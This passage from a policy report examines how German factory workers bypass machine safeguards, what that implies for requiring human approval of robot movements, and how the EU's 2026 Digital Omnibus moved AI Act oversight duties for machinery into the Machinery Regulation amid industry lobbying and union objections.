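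| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said workers bypass it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guard, such as a gate with a switch | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective device, such as a light barrier or two-hand control | 14.9% |

DGUV explains that people generally find protective devices such as light barriers less of a hindrance than gates. With a light barrier, workers can reach in as soon as the machine has stopped, whereas they have to open and shut a gate each time.

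### Time pressure and awkward machines

Respondents in the 2006 study could give any reason for bypassing safeguards. According to DGUV's full report, about 22% of the reasons given were saving time or working faster, 14% were time or performance pressure, and 7% were higher output, for a total of 43%.

OSHA lists time pressure among eight sources of robot hazards, along with control errors and mechanical failures. It says that employers often create the pressure and that workers sometimes put it on themselves. The agency is describing the rush to resume production after a stop, which is also when German workers most often bypass safeguards. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents said safeguards are bypassed during troubleshooting, compared with 52.1% for setup and 51.1% for repair. Many of the robot deaths in Layne's study occurred during similar work. OSHA does not say how often time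 pressure leads to an accident.

Poor machine design is another major cause. When inspectors asked about the 202 documented cases, about a quarter of the operators said bypassing made the work faster or more productive, and a similar share said it let them see what the machine was doing. In roughly 30 to 40% of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for automatic operation or setup, the machine offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributes much of the bypassing to machines that lack a safe mode for setup or troubleshooting. Of the machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so the problem was not limited to old ones.

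Managers often know that safeguards are being bypassed. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents had seen a case in which a superior knew a safeguard had been bypassed, and only 16.9% could say that this had never happened. In about 14% of the cases documented in the older study, operators said the firm expected them to bypass the guard.

Production pressure therefore erodes safeguards, but this is only indirect evidence about competition, because neither survey included questions about rivals. A factory with no competitors can still set demanding targets, and a worker may bypass a safety gate just to finish a tedious job sooner. Firms with fewer than 50 employees bypass safeguards on an estimated 37.1% of machines, compared with 23.1% in firms with more than 250. Small firms may face stronger competition, but they may also have older equipment or no dedicated safety staff.

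### The link to accidents

Among respondents who knew of managers tolerating bypassed safeguards, 36.8% reported an accident caused by bypassing, compared with 17.9% where managers did not tolerate it. Permanent bypassing may account for much of this gap, because it was nearly twice as common in the tolerant firms (10.9%, compared with 5.7%). The overall share of machines with a bypassed safeguard was 33% in the tolerant firms and 22.9% in the others, which seems too small a difference to double the accident figure.

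Another possible explanation is that some respondents supervised several companies and answered for all of them. Someone who oversees twenty firms is more likely to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident than someone who works for one, even if tolerance had no effect on accidents.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) reports that safety experts attribute about a quarter of accidents on stationary machines to bypassing. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year. The 2006 report counted almost 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents in German firms between 1996 and 2000, or at least 135,000 a year, and a quarter of those would be more than 30,000. Machine accidents may have become rarer since then. The official statistics do not record whether someone had bypassed a guard, so every total relies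 on expert opinion.

Inspectors found that 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 bypassed machines, though bypassing did not cause all of them. The inspectors rated the danger at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators rated it at 2.5. The people who decide to bypass a guard therefore seem to underestimate the risk.

### What this means for approval buttons

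Requiring approval for each movement would interrupt production far more than a gate does, because an approver might have to respond every few seconds, while a worker may open a gate a few times per shift. If workers bypass gates to save a minute, they would have a strong motive to bypass an approval step that could reduce the robot's output by more than a quarter.

An approval step is easier to defeat than a gate switch. Bypassing the switch requires a spare key or a piece of wire, which an inspector can look for. An approver only has to press "yes" without looking, which leaves no trace for an inspector to find.

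In more than two-thirds of documented cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, they also left it bypassed during automatic operation. If a firm let its workers switch off approvals temporarily, for example to clear a backlog, they might never switch them back on for many robots. A law requiring approval could therefore be followed mostly on paper, unless approvals were rare enough for people to take them seriously.

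### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include AI systems that serve as safety components of products that need an independent assessment before sale. A camera system that recognises people and stops a robot could qualify.

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

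- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A person can carry out the oversight Article 14 describes while the robot keeps working, so the article fits supervision by exception or monitoring with a stop button much better than approval of each movement. Requiring approval for each decision would be dangerous in a camera system that triggers a protective stop, because the robot would have to wait for a person before stopping.

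The Act does require prior approval in one case. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image of a crowd, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required human confirmation of each decision for machines too, but they did not.

Many learned controllers might never have come under Article 14 of the AI Act. If AI controls a robot arm's movements but a conventional scanner stops the arm, the manufacturer can argue that the AI is not a safety component. The Act would have mattered most for the sensors and software meant to prevent collisions.

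### The campaign against double regulation

Machine makers objected that a people-detecting camera on a robot would come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which they called double regulation. VDMA, the German machinery industry association, said the AI Act was creating uncertainty and delaying the use of industrial AI. Its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, argued that lawmakers could simplify the rules without opening loopholes because machine safety, including the use of AI, was "already strictly regulated" (VDMA).

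VDMA's written proposals went further, asking lawmakers to remove machinery from the AI Act's direct rules without adding new AI requirements to machinery law in exchange. In a position paper, the association also asked for a narrower definition of "safety component" that excluded parts a machine needs to function. A safety scanner would still have counted, because a robot can run without one, but the software that steers the arm probably would not have, even if a fault in it could injure someone.

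Siemens made the most direct appeal to competition. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, said in April 2026 that the company would prioritise AI investment in the United States and China if the European Union did not change its rules. Most of its planned €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026).

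The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, to press for an exemption for industrial AI, where possible, from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket" (Daily Maverick (2026)). According to heise online, he expected AI to cut costs and make industrial production more competitive. ZVEI, which represents the electrical and digital industries, had been complaining about double regulation for some time.

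Busch's threat is limited because EU product rules apply to any machine sold in Europe, wherever the manufacturer develops it. Siemens could develop a robot controller in Texas, but the controller would have to meet the same requirements to be sold in Munich. European factories have a stronger complaint, because they may pay more for their machines than competitors abroad and still have to sell their products at the same price.

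Unions argued that the exemption would endanger workers. IndustriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to the Parliament's negotiator on 6 May (industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026)). Its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Barthès, warned of "dangerous loopholes" in areas where workers' lives were at stake. The federation also asked whether there was any evidence that the existing arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately. It added that the wider plan would mean reopening 12 laws, which hardly looked like simplification (industriAll Europe).

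In its published arguments, VDMA did not estimate the cost of double regulation, and the unions did not estimate how many injuries the AI Act would prevent. The Commission had a study of machinery accidents under way to inform its list of high-risk machines. As of a meeting on 27 April, the researchers had collected and compared the data but were still deciding how to measure the risks, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*. Negotiators agreed on the new rules ten days later.

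### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The change to machinery law was part of a larger package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) said the deal gave the sector more leeway. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

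The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July and moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but only a handful of its articles apply to those in Section B. A manufacturer therefore no longer has to show that its camera system complies with the Act's Article 14.

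In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the annex that also contains the supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it writes under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments, concludes that they move the protection rather than remove it.

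VDMA got only part of what it wanted. Lawmakers removed machinery from the AI Act's direct rules, but they added the new requirements that the association had opposed. They also did not adopt its proposal to exclude parts that a machine needs to function. The new definition of "safety component" does exclude AI that has no bearing on safety and is used only for convenience, efficiency or automation, but AI whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

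That last rule could matter for learned controllers. A manufacturer may say that its controller only automates a task, while a union may reply that a wrong movement could crush someone. Who is right may depend on whether a separate scanner or force limit would prevent the injury.

### Removal, delay or relocation

Lawmakers changed the AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery before they began to apply. The duties were due to start in August 2027 and will now start in August 2028, the same date as for other products under the Act, such as lifts and toys.

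| Duty | Original plan | After the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers design the AI for human oversight (Article 14) | Directly under the AI Act from August 2027 | Through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 |
| Manufacturers keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents | Directly under the AI Act from August 2027 | Through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 |
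| Employers assign competent people to oversee the AI and inform workers about it (Article 26) | Directly under the AI Act from August 2027 | Not on the list of duties to transfer |
| An independent body assesses safety functions that use self-evolving AI | Under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | Unchanged |

The change mainly moves manufacturers' obligations to the Machinery Regulation and delays them by a year. Employers' obligations look closer to being removed, because that regulation is aimed at manufacturers and is poorly suited to rules about who supervises machines on a factory floor. Other EU law still requires employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, but it does not specifically require an employer to give someone the authority to override an AI system.

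industriAll Europe argued after the deal that the move was "not a technical adjustment" and would lead to a weaker, more fragmented system. It has since connected the issue to the arrival of humanoid robots in workplaces (industriAll Europe). Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make a similar case for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

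Ståhl and Romani say the Machinery Regulation currently contains nothing equivalent to the AI Act's duties, such as those on training data. But from January 2027 it will require machines with self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space, record data about safety decisions, and be correctable at all times. The forklift might therefore have to keep the missing record. It is less clear whether these rules cover a trained model that no longer changes after sale.

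EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the stated aim as reorganising the duties, and says their effectiveness will depend on the content of the Commission's delegated acts. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August that the Commission had started work, but it appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026.

The Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two months. The Commission would have to adopt the text by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. The amendments contain no fallback if the Commission is late, so the AI Act's direct rules would not return. Until official standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may follow those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but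 cannot create one.

Several industry associations also wanted to postpone the independent assessment of AI in machinery until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide had covered the subject. ETUC strongly opposed the delay, and the 2026 regulation did not include it.

Competitive pressure helped to change when and where the requirements would apply, and may have reduced the protection employers must give workers. It did not abolish the manufacturer's duty to allow for human oversight. The dispute provides little evidence about human approval of individual movements, since Article 14 never required it.

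### Policy in the United States and China

Merz and Busch compared Europe with two countries whose governments promote robots. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for investing in new manufacturing technology, including robotics, and for identifying federal rules that hold back AI. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, a procedure that can lead to tariffs. A presidential order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

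China relies more on industrial planning. The government's annual work report in March 2025 named embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines, among the industries of the future. By November, the state planning agency was worried that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar. The government wanted rapid growth but saw a risk that too many competitors would crowd out research.

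These policies affect how many robots firms buy and who makes them more than how people supervise the robots. The American measures left the voluntary robot standard and OSHA's rules on machine guarding in place. China has long based its national standards for industrial robots on ISO 10218, so an ordinary robot there can also run in automatic mode without a person approving each movement. A European factory would gain no additional freedom to run robots without such approval by moving to either country.

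The difference could grow as learned controllers spread. From 2028, a manufacturer that uses AI in a safety function will probably have to design it for human oversight before selling it in Europe. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement for robots. If European buyers pay more as a result, industry will probably ask for further relief, and the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation could come under the same pressure as those in the AI Act.

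### When the market favours safeguards

Competition can also improve safeguards, particularly those that speed up production. In the newer German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards as an effective way to prevent bypassing, more than chose any other measure. For example, a camera system that can tell a person from a machine part stops the robot less often, so workers have less reason to disable it. In Pohang, replacing the fixed-distance rule with a learned monitor would have shortened production time by about 11%, so a supplier that could certify such a monitor would have a valuable product.

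Customers can demand safer machines, as American employers do when they write the robot safety standard into contracts with integrators. In Germany, 56.3% of respondents said their companies considered the risk of bypassed safeguards when buying machinery. The share was 65.2% in large companies but 34.0% in small ones, which also bypass safeguards more. Large buyers may therefore improve the machines that small firms use if manufacturers sell the same model to both.

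Customers can also push manufacturers to help them bypass safeguards. A manufacturer that wants to keep a customer may supply what the production manager asks for, even if it endangers the operator. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff bypass safeguards during installation or servicing. In 19 of the 202 cases documented for the 2006 study, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguards, and in ten cases a key, code or other means of doing so came with the machine.

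Insurers have a more consistent interest in safety, because they pay for the injuries. German law requires the industrial accident insurers to adjust each firm's contributions to its accident record, so a firm with many injuries pays more. The insurers also paid for the research on bypassing. Otto (2022) writes in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* that their prevention work will now focus more on managers, and calls superiors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to bypass. Even so, workers bypass safeguards on more than a quarter of machines under this system. A firm gains extra output from a bypassed machine every day and may go years without an accident on it.

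Shared standards reduce the disadvantage of being careful because competitors bear similar costs. Robot makers compete fiercely, but their experts helped write the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which added many safety functions while relaxing the reliability required of some. The added functions work automatically and rarely slow a robot when nobody is near it, which probably made it easier for manufacturers to agree on them. Requiring human approval for each movement would reduce every customer's output, so manufacturers would have much more reason to oppose it.
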